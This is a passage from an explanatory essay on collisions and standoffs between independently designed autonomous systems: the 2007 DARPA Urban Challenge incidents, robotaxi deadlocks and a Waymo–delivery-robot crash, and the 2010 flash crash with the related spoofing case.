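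A pause also caused the incident half an hour later. Knight Rider had merged in front of Ben and left no room for its chase car, which had to follow Ben. On George Boulevard, vehicles started in the left lane and had to move to the right lane before the end of the road. To reunite Knight Rider with its chase car, DARPA paused Knight Rider as soon as it had moved right, expecting Ben to carry on past in the left lane. But Ben had already checked the right lane, found enough space and begun to merge. It was heading for a stationary car, and DARPA paused it just in time.

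Ben's merge relied on the car ahead continuing to move, and DARPA's decision relied on Ben staying in its lane. Cars in ordinary traffic rarely stop dead just after changing lanes, so a designer could reasonably leave that case out, but in this race officials could stop any car by radio. These radio stops were meant to prevent collisions, but here one produced abnormal behaviour that nearly caused a collision.

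Fletcher and colleagues described this incident differently in the manuscript of the joint paper. They wrote that DARPA paused Knight Rider so that the faster Ben could overtake, and that Ben changed lanes regardless because its software did not cover the case. The published paper, which thanks a member of Ben's team for information, adds that Ben had checked for space first. The published version is probably better informed, but it is also more favorable to Ben's designers.

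### What prevented contact

People interrupted the sequence of events in the two earliest incidents. Talos avoided Caroline in their first encounter, and later Odin, largely through its own reactions. Both times, its software had classified the other car as moving. It did not classify Ben, Skynet or, in a later encounter, the creeping Caroline as moving. Talos hit Skynet and Caroline, but missed Ben because Ben was well off to one side and stopped again.

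Five encounters are too few for statistics, but they fit how the software worked. They also imply, oddly, that a brisk driver was safer around Talos than a hesitant one. A team that made its car creep through junctions out of caution would have made that car harder for Talos to deal with.

### Was the MIT–Cornell collision just a bug?

The MIT–Cornell collision could be blamed on a bug in Talos rather than on clashing assumptions. Talos's software built its map of drivable space by marking out lanes in ground that was otherwise forbidden. This often left a thin strip of forbidden ground between neighbouring lanes, so the programmers added a step that made the strip drivable. Shortly before the junction where the cars collided, two lanes merged into one. The software correctly stopped drawing the left lane there, but it kept making the ground beside the right lane drivable, which left that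 lane 3 metres too wide. Fletcher and colleagues write that if the width had been correct, Talos would have had to queue behind Skynet's chase car.

They regard the bug as a gap in test coverage that needs little further analysis. They argue that the other factors were "more than just bugs" because they reflected hard trade-offs. For example, Skynet's phantom obstacles and Talos's poor detection of slow movement were drawbacks of two different ways of grouping noisy laser readings. The phantom obstacles also made Skynet stop and start, producing the slow movement that Talos detected poorly.

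Both cars drove for hours with nothing worse than scrapes, which Fletcher and colleagues take as one sign that the collision came from confounding assumptions across the two designs. This argument is weak because a bug that appears only where lanes merge just before a junction would also leave a car unharmed for hours.

The other three incidents are better evidence of clashing assumptions, because fixing the bug that drew lanes too wide would probably not have changed them. The zone where Talos hit Caroline had no lanes, and Fletcher and colleagues report no drawing error at the junctions where Talos met Odin and Ben.

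The trade-offs may have been easier than Fletcher and colleagues suggest, because rival teams had the "was moving" flag. Recognising cars directly would have been harder. When the engineers ran a vehicle detector on Talos's recorded data after the race, it detected Skynet and the chase car in only a fraction of the frames and falsely detected vehicles among trees and clutter.

The engineers' accounts differ on why Talos passed the chase car. Leonard and colleagues don't mention the drawing error, and write that the software mistook the chase car for a fixed roadside feature, such as a tree or a barrier. Both accounts may be right, since Talos needed both a reason to go round the car and the room to do it. A team member told Oren that Skynet had stalled because of a bug in its throttle controller, but the joint analysis attributes the stall to a phantom obstacle and doesn't mention the throttle.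 The logs are more reliable than a remark made soon after the crash, but the remark shows how readily people blame a bug.

### Changing one thing at a time

Fletcher and colleagues identify four changes that could have altered the outcome, arguing from the logs and from how the software worked.

Without the bug, Talos would have queued behind Skynet, which found a path moments later and would have driven away. The bug was therefore necessary for this collision at this moment, but a collision might also have been possible without it. Skynet's software would wait several minutes before resetting itself, while Talos could try to pass a stationary vehicle after 10 seconds wherever DARPA's rules allowed. If Skynet had stayed stuck for longer, Talos might have driven round it even without the bug.

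If Skynet had moved off at more than 3 metres per second, Talos's software would have marked a no-go area in front of it, and Talos would have given way as it did to Odin. Talos might have had to brake hard, because Skynet would have needed a moment to reach that speed from a standstill. The lane would still have been 3 metres too wide, but the cars would not have collided, so the bug alone was not enough to cause the collision. The speed threshold, which was working as intended, mattered as much as the bug.

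If Skynet had stayed where it was, Talos would have completed its pass, so MIT's design could cope with a stationary object in that position, even with the bug. The collision therefore depended on what both cars did, and partly on luck, since Skynet happened to find a path just as Talos pulled out. This does not put the blame on Skynet, which was only trying to finish a turn it had begun before Talos arrived.

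Fletcher and colleagues propose that an emergency planner should penalise crossing the lane edge but not forbid it, and should prioritise avoiding a collision while braking as hard as possible. The road was one-way, so Talos could have left its lane without meeting oncoming traffic. Braking at 5 metres per second squared from 2 metres per second would have stopped it in 40 centimetres, but Skynet would still have been moving towards it, so the cars might have touched anyway.

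This last change affects only the final half-second and doesn't keep the cars out of dangerous situations. Its advantage is that MIT's engineers don't have to predict what another team's car will do. A price ceiling for the booksellers has a similar advantage.

### How far one race can be trusted

All seven incidents come from one day and one course, and the vehicles were prototypes. MIT's team had 18 months to develop its system and aimed to get a first working version of every part. More mature vehicles would presumably detect fewer phantom obstacles and stall less often, so other cars would encounter less unexpected behavior. Oren's impression was that problematic encounters dropped sharply once the weaker robots had left the course. Having fewer cars may explain part of that drop, since only six remained after Caroline's retirement, which makes 15 possible pairs instead of 55. Talos still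 had three more incidents after that.

Talos was involved in five of the seven incidents, but this may partly reflect who compiled the list. MIT's engineers had all of Talos's logs, while an encounter between two other cars could have gone unrecorded if the webcast cameras didn't capture it. Even a collision could be missed, as when Oren described the contact between Talos and Skynet as the first between robots in the race, although Talos had hit Caroline about an hour and a half earlier.

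DARPA's pauses also limit the evidence, because nobody can know whether Skynet and XAV-250 would have resolved their encounter on their own, or whether Ben would have detected Knight Rider and braked. We therefore can't work out from the list how often clashing assumptions lead to a collision when nobody intervenes.

The investigators had themselves built Talos and Skynet, the two vehicles that collided, though they invited the teams behind Caroline, XAV-250 and Ben to contribute or comment. Race officials were more independent. Oren reports that an aircraft circled the site all day so that officials could replay incidents, and DARPA says they spent the night reviewing data on each team's infractions. But their job was to score the race, and aerial footage could not have shown that Talos's software had classed Skynet as a static object.

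## Driverless cars and robots from different makers sharing space

The eleven vehicles in the 2007 race shared a closed course for one day. Companies now run driverless taxis in ordinary traffic, and in a few cities competing fleets use the same streets. Few of their encounters have been publicly documented so far. The main cases are two standoffs in Austin, Texas, in autumn 2026 and a low-speed collision between a taxi and a delivery robot in Los Angeles in December 2024. Nobody appears to have published vehicle logs from any of them, so outsiders can't analyze them as Fletcher and colleagues did the collision between Talos and Skynet.

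### The Austin standoffs

Austin is the only city where Waymo, Zoox and Tesla all carry passengers in driverless cars, according to *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. According to the article, Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, started paid rides there in March 2025 and has about 250 cars in the city. Amazon's Zoox began putting its vehicles on downtown streets in March 2026, and Tesla opened its Cybercab to the public on 4 September.

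Within eight weeks of Tesla's launch, pedestrians had filmed a Tesla Cybercab, a Waymo and a Zoox blocking one another. Herger (2026), in *First Robotaxi Triell*, posted the video on 26 October and called it the first three-way case, after earlier "duels". According to 凤凰网, a white Waymo and a Zoox met head-on in a narrow street with cars parked on both sides, and the Cybercab got caught up in it. The person filming added that the Waymo kept edging forward and did not give way, while the Cybercab tried to back up to make room. The cars moved back and forth several times without clearing the street. Neither account gives the length of the blockage or how it ended.

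Both sources are weak. Herger is a blogger and doesn't say where the standoff happened. The article that places it in Austin came from a user account on the portal's self-publishing platform. No established news outlet seems to have investigated, and none of the three companies appears to have commented. Still, the video makes it hard to doubt that the three cars met and got stuck.

The cause is much less certain. According to the article on 凤凰网, the cause is algorithms that work independently and cannot negotiate priority across brands. That may be right, but video filmed from the pavement can't confirm it, because a Waymo edging forward after its software has found a slightly better path looks the same as one following guidance from a remote employee.

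In the November case, passenger Chase Dowling was riding in a Cybercab when it ended up nose to nose with a Waymo, with another Waymo right behind. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) reproduces two of his photographs, one from inside the car, where the screen still showed "Arriving soon", and one from the street. The photographs show where the cars stood, but only Dowling's account supports the claim that the Waymo in front had turned right at a traffic light into the wrong lane.

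If Dowling is right, the trouble began with an ordinary driving error by one car. A human driving the Cybercab would have been just as stuck, with no room to move forwards or backwards. The October standoff is a better candidate for a clash of assumptions, because no car in it is known to have broken a traffic rule.

No one is known to have been hurt in either standoff, and robotaxis have a good safety record overall. Alvarez cites Waymo's own data, in which its cars had 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 271 million miles. Presumably they drove nearly all of those miles among human drivers, so the figure is little help in judging encounters between robotaxis.

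Blocked streets still inconvenience a city, and they can be dangerous when an ambulance needs to get through. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in March that Austin had logged 230 issues with self-driving cars since 2023, including collisions, near misses, blocked traffic and cars that ignored police directions. In San Antonio, police and firefighters have guidance on handling an unresponsive car, including how to contact the vendor. At a standoff like the one in October, they would have to contact three vendors, since each could move only its own car.

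### How cautious cars get stuck

A *deadlock* is a state in which each agent waits for another to act, so none does. It doesn't take bad software. Suppose two cars, each 2 metres wide, meet where parked vehicles leave 4.8 metres of clear road. There are 80 centimetres to spare, and two patient human drivers would probably squeeze past. Now suppose that both cars' software insists on 30 centimetres from a parked vehicle and 50 centimetres from an oncoming one. Passing then takes 5.1 metres, so neither car has an acceptable path. The deadlock builds up like this:

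1. Each car enters the narrow stretch while the part it can detect is empty.
2. They meet, neither finds a path with the required margins, and both stop.
3. Each car's software is set to continue once the way ahead is clear. The way will clear only if the other car moves, so both keep waiting.
4. A third car pulls up behind one of them and stops at its usual following distance. Now that car can't reverse either.

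Each of these steps avoids contact, and a car that stops for an obstacle does what its designers intended. The simplifying assumption is that someone else will clear the way. In a test against a human driver, the human would normally back up or wave the car through.

Computer scientists have dealt with the same problem since the 1960s, when programs that shared memory or a printer could block each other. In their standard account, this happens only when four conditions all hold: only one user can have the resource at a time, each user keeps what it has while waiting for more, nobody can take it away, and the users are waiting for each other in a loop. On a narrow street, the resource is a stretch of road. A car that reverses breaks the second condition by giving up its stretch. A tow truck or a police officer breaks the third by making a car give up its stretch.

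When two cars are stopped nose to nose, reversing works only if one car backs up and the other uses the room. Suppose both are programmed to wait 10 seconds, back up 5 metres, check for a clear road and drive on. They back up at the same moment, which leaves 10 metres of empty road between them, and both advance until they are nose to nose again. Computer scientists call this *livelock*, meaning that the agents keep moving but make no progress. Neither program has a way to break the cycle, so it can repeat until a person steps in.

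If both cars wait the same fixed time before reversing, they clash every time, so the usual fix is a random delay. If each car waits a random time between 0 and 10 seconds, and needs one second to detect that the other has started to reverse, they clash only when their delays fall within a second of each other. The chance of that is 1 − 0.9², or 19%, and the chance of three clashes in a row is about 0.7%.

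Cars from different makers are less likely than identical cars to have equal timers, which should help break ties. But breaking a tie also depends on how the other design responds. If the Cybercab in October backed up to let the Waymo through, but the Zoox was blocking the Waymo's path, reversing made no difference. Or one car's software may require a longer clear stretch before advancing than the other car ever frees by reversing. The filmer's account of the Cybercab's repeated attempts fits both explanations, as well as equal timers, so it doesn't show which is correct. Messages between vehicles could determine which car reverses, if all the makers used the same ones.

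Waymos also block other Waymos, so deadlocks can occur even between cars from the same maker. California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle 'Standoff' in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* describes a video from November 2024 in which two Waymos sat behind an Amazon van while a third, coming the other way, had stopped partway past it, with a fourth stuck behind the third. Seven months earlier, six Waymos had blocked a motorway on-ramp in the city. Miami New Times reports a similar scene with two Waymos at a junction in Miami Beach, though the video lasts only 21 seconds, too short to show that the cars were stuck for long.

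Carscoops describes another San Francisco case, in which two Waymos may have touched lightly while one was turning in a tight street. A third arrived, detected an obstruction and stopped, blocking the street completely. Banafa, the AI expert California Insider consulted, attributes such standoffs to cars being cautious and each acting alone: "too much caution can lead to indecision or minor bumps". His explanation applies equally to cars from the same maker and cars from different makers.

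These cases weaken the argument on 凤凰网 that the October standoff happened because the cars had three separate designs. Three Waymos might have done no better on that street. But having several makers does change who can fix the problem. When two Waymos block each other, Waymo controls the software in both, so it can replay both logs and add a rule about which car backs up, but it can't add such a rule to a Zoox.

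### The Waymo and the delivery robot

Shortly before 7 p.m. on 27 December 2024, a Waymo car turning right in Los Angeles hit a Serve Robotics delivery robot, a small machine that carries orders along pavements. This is probably the best-documented collision so far between autonomous machines from different makers on a public street.

Waymo had to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Platform Aeronaut, a private fleet-tracking site, has a copy, *Report 30270-9560*. The report doesn't name Serve, but the month, city, manoeuvre and speed all match. By Waymo's account, its car had a green light and its right indicator on. The robot was on the crosswalk of the street the car was about to enter, facing a steady red hand. The robot stopped in the far left lane, so the Waymo began its turn into the far right lane. The robot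 then set off again, and the front of the car hit it at 4 miles per hour (1.8 metres per second).

TechCrunch's article, preserved in the AI Incident Database's *A Waymo robotaxi and a Serve delivery robot collided in Los Angeles* (2024), gives a slightly different account. In a video that circulated online, the robot reached the kerb, backed up slightly to correct its position and started towards the ramp, and then the Waymo hit it. A Waymo spokesperson also said the robot had paused at the kerb, not in the left lane. TechCrunch could not confirm from the footage that the robot had crossed against the signal. It reported no damage to either machine, whereas Waymo's own report lists damage to both.

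Where the robot paused helps explain why it paused. A robot that halts in the middle of a crosswalk might be giving way, whereas one that backs off a kerb and tries again is correcting a failed manoeuvre. The second case is closer to what Skynet was doing at Main Circuit when it stopped, reversed and crept forward.

When TechCrunch asked whether the car had detected the robot, Waymo's spokesperson said that the system had correctly classified it as an inanimate object, and that the software drives more cautiously around pedestrians and children. "Inanimate" means only that the robot was not a person or an animal. It does not show that the software expected the robot to stay still, since cars are inanimate too. Waymo has not disclosed whether its software allowed for the robot to start moving again. The case resembles that of Talos, whose software treated slow objects as fixed, but there is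 not enough evidence to say that the Waymo made the same assumption. According to the spokesperson, the Waymo braked hard once the robot entered its lane, so its software did react to the movement. Assuming a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the car would have needed only about another 30 centimetres to stop from its speed at impact.

Serve disclosed less, and didn't explain how the robot's software had classified the car or whether it had detected the car at all. It did confirm that a remote supervisor was controlling the robot at the time, as was still its practice for crossing junctions. A person may well have decided when the robot should cross, perhaps expecting a turning car to give way to it on the crosswalk as most drivers would to a pedestrian. If so, the collision was between an autonomous car and a robot under human control.

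Considering what would have happened with a person in place of either machine helps only a little in explaining this collision. The Waymo would have driven more cautiously around a pedestrian, according to the company, and might have waited. It is hard to predict whether a human driver would have avoided the robot, because a small robot is easy to miss in the dark. The collision can reasonably be read as a clash of assumptions, since Waymo's design may not have allowed enough for a stopped robot to restart, and Serve's procedure may have relied on cars to yield. Confirming this would require both companies' logs.

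The two machines stayed locked together for about a minute before moving on. Serve told TechCrunch that none of its robots had collided with a robotaxi before. Both companies confirmed that they had been in touch to avoid similar incidents, but neither said what it would change.

### What US crash reports can reveal

NHTSA's page on its crash data gives no count of crashes between automated vehicles from different makers, and such a count would be hard to produce from the data. Under the agency's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, companies must report certain crashes in which an automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. Platform Aeronaut's *SGO Crash Reports* lists 2,686 reports from 11 manufacturers, counting only vehicles it could match to the fleets it tracks.

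Collisions between autonomous machines are hard to identify in the reports, which record what a vehicle hit but not whether the other vehicle was driving itself. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025), which analyzed the reports up to July 2024, describes a "Crash With" field with entries that include passenger car, SUV, van and pickup. A Zoox would look like any other vehicle in that field. Even the Serve robot was listed as "Other, see Narrative".

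Two other fields come closer to identifying collisions between different companies' automated vehicles. NHTSA gives reports of the same crash the same incident number, so a shared number on reports from two competing companies would strongly suggest such a collision. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* defines the second field, which since 2023 has listed other companies expected to report the crash. An entry there doesn't prove that two automated vehicles collided, since the manufacturer and the operator of a single car may both have to report it.

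Rule changes have since made the shared number less useful. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, an amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 ended most duplicate reporting, so usually only one company now reports a crash that involves two. The amendment also set a minimum level of property damage for less severe crashes, which may exclude the gentle contacts that hesitant robotaxis are most likely to have. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep the narrative confidential, and the other car's make is most likely to appear there. These changes reduce companies' paperwork, and NHTSA still receives reports of serious crashes, but they came just before several fleets began to share streets. When the Cybercab opened to the public in Austin, NHTSA's published files ran only to 15 May 2026, almost four months earlier.

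There seems to be no publicly known crash between driverless cars from different makers. Such encounters have been rare, so this isn't strong evidence that they are safe. Suppose one in every thousand vehicles that a robotaxi meets belongs to a competing fleet, which is a high estimate for most cities and years. If those meetings were as risky as any other, 2,686 crashes would include, on average, fewer than three between competing fleets, and even a rate several times higher would be hard to detect. The order doesn't cover standoffs without contact.

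### Collisions that only look similar

Some robot collisions resemble these cases but have different causes. In July 2021, three robots collided at an Ocado warehouse in Erith, south-east London, and started a fire. Ocado is a British online grocer that also licenses its warehouse technology to other retailers. Its robots run on a grid above stacks of crates, passing very close to one another at several metres per second.

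Central software plans the routes for all of Ocado's robots, so no robot has to predict what its neighbour will do. If two robots still end up in the same place, the cause lies within one company's system, such as a robot that stalled or a position that the software got wrong. The software does rely on assumptions, such as that each robot is where it last reported. But Ocado's engineers could inspect every part of the system and test the parts together, which the makers of Talos and Skynet couldn't do before their cars met.

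Late in the morning of 16 November 2026, an oncoming SUV hit one of two driverless Waymo cars stopped at a junction on Van Buren Street in Phoenix at speed. No decision by either Waymo was involved. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* compiles the local reports. According to Waymo, the impact pushed the car into the other Waymo in the next lane, and it also hit the vehicle behind. Three people went to hospital, and the SUV's driver was in critical condition. Police suspected that speed had contributed.

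A search of crash reports for contact between two automated vehicles could well turn up this crash. Both cars ran the same maker's software, and both were stationary. The SUV would have pushed one into the other in the same way if either had been an ordinary parked car.

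## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices fell 5–6% in four and a half minutes, then recovered most of the loss over the next 15 minutes. No news explained either movement. Unlike the robotaxi standoffs, the crash left a record of every trade. Researchers have gone through it second by second but still disagree about the cause, partly because they have no access to the specifications of the trading programs that were running that day (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016, *The Flash Crash*).

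Staff of two US regulators published the official report on the crash nearly five months later. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures.

### Futures, market makers and liquidity

A *future* is a contract whose value depends on a price at a later date. The E-mini is a future on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and trades electronically on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). One contract was worth about $55,000 that day. A fund that owns shares can sell E-minis to protect itself against a fall in prices, because a gain on the futures would offset the loss on the shares. Traders can also buy and sell the index through SPY, a fund that holds the index's shares and trades like a share.

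The order book is an electronic list of offers to buy and sell, sorted by price. *Liquidity* is how much can be bought or sold quickly without moving the price much. In early May 2010 about 500 E-mini contracts were typically on offer at the best price, and the smallest price step was a quarter of an index point. If there had been buy orders for 500 contracts at every step, a sudden sale of 2,000 contracts would have used up the orders at four steps and lowered the best price by one point, or about 0.1%, until new buyers arrived.

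*Market makers* supply much of this liquidity. They buy from people who want to sell now, and sell to someone else soon after for slightly more. High-frequency traders do something similar with very fast programs, often holding a contract for only a few seconds. No E-mini trader was obliged to keep trading when conditions worsened.

### The fund's sale

Markets were already nervous that day about Greek debt. By 2:30 p.m. the buy side of the E-mini's order book had shrunk to 45% of its size earlier in the day, according to Gensler (2010), in *Remarks, Swap Execution Facility Conference*, who chaired the CFTC at the time. At 2:32 a mutual fund group, later identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings. It used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, whatever the price and however long it took.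 (Times here are Eastern.)

Algorithms with such settings were ordinary products. In testimony in May 2010, the CFTC described an investor picking an algorithm from a drop-down menu, setting the largest share of total volume it could trade, and clicking "OK". This setting relies on the simplifying assumption that heavy trading means plenty of buyers, which is true on most days. At the average volume of the three days before the crash, about 5,900 contracts a minute, the program would have sold some 530 a minute and finished in about two hours and twenty minutes.

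The fund had made one other sale of similar size in the preceding year. The TRADE's *Mutual fund algo was 'flash crash' smoking gun*, which summarises the staff report, says that the program used for that sale considered price and time as well as volume, with some trading by hand. Selling the first 75,000 contracts that way took five hours. So the fund knew of a gentler method, and dropping the price limit in a nervous market was at least careless and arguably unreasonable, even by itself. But it would have done little harm if volume had kept its usual meaning.

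Trading volume stopped indicating how easily the market could absorb sales because high-frequency traders keep their holdings small and rely on passing contracts on within seconds. On 6 May too few buyers wanted to keep the contracts, so the traders increasingly passed them to one another. In the 14 seconds just before 2:45:28, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total volume, but ended up with only about 200 more than they had started with. Gensler compared this to a long ping-pong rally, which is different from winning the point. The fund's program counted all of these trades as volume.

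### How volume can feed on itself

A small model shows how the two rules could reinforce each other. It is only an illustration, and it leaves prices out. Let *s*(*t*) be the number of contracts the fund sells in minute *t*. Let *V* be the volume that others would trade anyway, and *k* the number of trades that each contract sold by the fund produces as it changes hands. The 9% rule then gives:

s(t+1) = 0.09(V + k·s(t))

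If sales settle at a constant level *s*, then *s* = 0.09*V* / (1 − 0.09*k*). With *V* at 10,000 contracts a minute:

| Trades per contract sold (k) | Fund's steady sales per minute | Total volume per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 1,636 | 18,182 |
| 10 | 9,000 | 100,000 |
| 12 | no steady level | grows without limit |

The first row is a baseline in which the fund's sales add nothing to the volume. In practice *k* is at least 1 if the program counts its own sales. Raising *k* from 5 to 10 has a much larger effect than raising it from 0 to 5, because the denominator approaches zero. It reaches zero at *k* = 1/0.09, or about 11.1. Above that, each minute's sales produce enough volume to make the program sell more in the next minute.

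Even at *k* = 10, sales take time to grow. Starting from nothing, the fund sells 900 contracts in the first minute, 1,710 in the second and 2,439 in the third, and it takes ten minutes to reach about 5,900 a minute. Somebody watching the program would have had time to notice the increase.

The result depends on 0.09 times *k*, just as the booksellers' result depended on the product of their two pricing factors, and the fund chose only the 0.09. It could not have looked up *k* beforehand, because *k* depends on other firms' private rules and on how many real buyers are in the market. A cap of, say, 1,000 contracts a minute would have stopped the growth at any value of *k*.

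The trading data are harder to interpret than the model, but the feedback was probably real and modest until the last minute or so of the fall. The fund sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45:28, or 2,600 a minute. If the program kept to its 9%, total volume averaged about 29,000 contracts a minute, roughly five times the level of the previous three days. Other people were selling too, so part of the increase belongs in *V*. High-frequency traders' share of volume was about 33% between 2:41 and 2:44, no higher than usual, and jumped to about half only at the end. That is hard to reconcile with a *k* near 10 for most of the fall, unless other kinds of trader were also passing contracts around.

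### From futures to one-cent shares

Gensler's figures for the 13 minutes of falling prices show the shortage of buyers. Fundamental sellers, meaning those who keep their positions overnight, sold about 80,000 contracts, including the fund's 35,000. Fundamental buyers took only about 50,000. Other traders had to hold the remaining 30,000, and most of them wanted a much lower price to do so.

Many of the buyers were arbitrageurs, who buy something where it is cheap and sell its equivalent where it is more expensive. They bought E-minis and sold SPY or the shares in the index, which spread the fall from the Chicago futures market to the stock market. Between 2:41 and 2:44, the high-frequency traders sold contracts they had bought earlier, and the E-mini dropped 3%. The fund's program sold faster because trading volume was rising.

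By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the E-mini's order book, less than 1% of the morning's level. The exchange's automatic safeguard then stopped trading for five seconds. It does this when it detects a chain of orders, each sale triggering the next, that would move the E-mini's price more than 6 index points, about 0.6% at the time. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange matched none. It then reopened trading with an auction, as on an ordinary morning. Buyers had returned, and the price began to rise.

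The fund's program kept selling until 2:51. If it completed the sale by then, it sold the remaining 40,000 contracts in under six minutes, nearly three times as fast as before the pause, while prices were rising. So it took a lack of buyers as well as rapid selling to cause a crash.

Individual shares had not yet seen the worst of the crash. Many firms had paused their trading programs because of the violent price movements, and others had cut the amounts they offered or widened the gap between their buying and selling prices. Pausing to check data is prudent and does no harm as long as other firms keep trading, but on 6 May too many firms paused at once.

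Two more assumptions then failed together. Many small investors had left stop-loss orders, which tell a broker to sell once a share falls to a chosen price. Anyone who sets one at $38 expects to sell for about $38. Market makers in shares had to quote prices for buying and selling, and some met this duty with *stub quotes*, such as an offer to buy at one cent or to sell at $100,000, which they never expected anyone to accept. When the serious orders were gone, only stub quotes were left. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000 a share.

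Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices 60% or more away from their 2:40 levels. That evening, the exchanges and the brokerage industry's regulator met and agreed to cancel trades that were clearly errors. This spared people who had sold for pennies. Those who had sold at 50% below the earlier price had also done badly, but the 60% count didn't include them.

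### What the account records show

Many people blamed high-frequency traders for breaking under pressure. The best test of this comes from Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash* (2017), who had the CFTC's records of every regular E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, with the account on each side. (Their paper marks the start of the fund's sale as 2:32 Central time. This is a slip, since their own calculations put it at 1:32 in Chicago.)

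More than 15,000 accounts traded over the four days. Kirilenko and colleagues picked out those that bought and sold throughout the day but kept their net position small. They labelled the 16 most active accounts in this group as High Frequency Traders and the rest as Market Makers. They based the labels on only the first three days, because a trader who panicked on 6 May and accumulated contracts would otherwise have dropped out of the group under study.

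They then measured, second by second, how each group's holdings changed with current and recent price changes, and tested whether this relationship was different during the fall. It was different for the Market Makers, but the test found no significant change for the High Frequency Traders. The two groups together never held a net position of more than 6,000 contracts during the four days, a fifth of the gap Gensler described.

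As far as the records show, the high-frequency programs therefore operated normally throughout. Talos and Skynet collided while one of them was in a recovery mode, but the crash did not require any program to be in such a mode. The limits that kept each firm safe on quiet days still applied on 6 May, and together they let the firms take on far less than the fund and others wanted to sell.

Although High Frequency Traders did not change their behaviour, it still did harm. On ordinary days, they accounted for about 34% of the volume sold to waiting buy orders, but 55% of the last 100 contracts sold before the price stepped down. They quickly took the last buy orders at the better price, leaving slower traders with the next price. During the crash, shortly before the pause, they also aggressively sold about 2,000 contracts as prices fell. In a version of their study dated May 2014, Kirilenko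 and colleagues conclude that these traders did not cause the crash but did make it worse.

The records behind this finding cover only completed trades, so they would not show whether a trader had made the market more fragile by cancelling all its waiting buy orders. Thirteen minutes is also a short time in which to detect a change, so finding "no significant change" does not rule one out.

The study also isn't independent support for the staff report, because the report's account of the futures market drew partly on an early draft of the study. The work of Aldrich and colleagues is more useful. They examined the order book at millisecond resolution, including orders that never traded, and found the staff report's explanation consistent with the data. They also built a simulation in which the risk of another such crash depends on the ratio of fast traders who use up liquidity to slower traders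 who have a view on what shares are worth.

### Broken links between markets

The finance researchers Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen emphasize a different cause. Arbitrageurs normally connect a large seller in one market with buyers in all the others. In *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash*, Menkveld (2017) argues that this connection had weakened by the time prices collapsed, so a seller of E-minis could reach only the buyers in Chicago.

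Prices for the same thing drifted apart. Seconds before shares in the manufacturer 3M fell steeply, quotes on one exchange moved well away from those on the others. The E-mini and SPY also diverged. Yueshen reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that at the widest point, sellers were asking over 1% less for the E-mini than buyers were offering for SPY. Traders normally compete to exploit far smaller gaps. He and Menkveld estimate that the fund lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or 2.4% to 5.6% of the whole sale, by selling in the wrong market.

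This account is largely compatible with the official one. It adds another assumption, that a price in Chicago reflects demand everywhere, and explains why a sale that was small relative to the whole US share market could do so much damage. It is less clear that the broken link caused the turmoil. Arbitrageurs may well stop when prices move too fast for them to be sure of completing both halves of a trade, in which case the break is a symptom. The published paper, *The Flash Crash* in *Management Science*, itself calls the evidence "suggestive".

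Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of SPY trades began to arrive late at about the time the crash started, and that the delay grew. This could explain why arbitrageurs withdrew, because a trader comparing a current E-mini price with an old SPY price can't tell whether the gap between them is a real opportunity. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the rules required the late reports to carry a label, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. Aldrich and colleagues call this preliminary, and heavy trading may simply have overloaded the reporting system. The staff report also examined data delays and did not consider them the primary cause.

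### The spoofing case

In 2015 US authorities named Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from London, as a further cause of the crash. He had been *spoofing*, or placing orders he intended to cancel in order to mislead other traders. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction* (2016), his program placed four to six very large sell orders, usually at least three or four price steps above the best offer. When the market moved, the program moved the orders too, within half a second on average, so almost nobody could buy from them.

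The trick exploited other traders' simplifying assumption that orders in the book were real attempts to trade. Many of their programs compared the number of buy and sell orders and treated a surplus of sell orders as a sign that the price would fall. Sarao could then buy cheaply and cancel his sell orders. This counts as an attack rather than a clash because he intended to mislead.

On 6 May he ran the program for more than four hours and 25 minutes. According to Hedgeweek, the order found that his fake offers totaled between $170 million and $200 million or more, and made up 20–29% of the sell side of the book. In November 2016 he pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2016). The settlement announced in the CFTC's *Release Number 7480-16* called for more than $38 million and a permanent trading ban. The CFTC also alleged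 that his orders had "directly contributed" to the crash, but according to the legal commentary in FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case*, this claim is unsupported.

Navinder Sarao's guilt does not establish what would have happened without him. The court found that E-mini prices fell by somewhat more than one price step, on average, while his program was active. On 6 May they fell by more than 200 steps. He switched the program on 3,653 times over about five years, and there was one flash crash in that time. On the day of the crash, he cancelled his orders at 2:40 p.m., just before the steepest part of the fall.

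Aldrich and colleagues tested the mechanism directly and found little or no relationship between a surplus of sell orders deep in the book, where Sarao kept his, and later price movements. They think it highly unlikely that he caused the crash, but concede that some firm's program might have reacted to those deep orders and stopped trading, which nobody outside the firms can rule out. His orders may have made a fragile market slightly more fragile, but the fund's sale is a much better candidate for the trigger because it was large and unusually fast.

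### Pauses, price limits and the end of stub quotes

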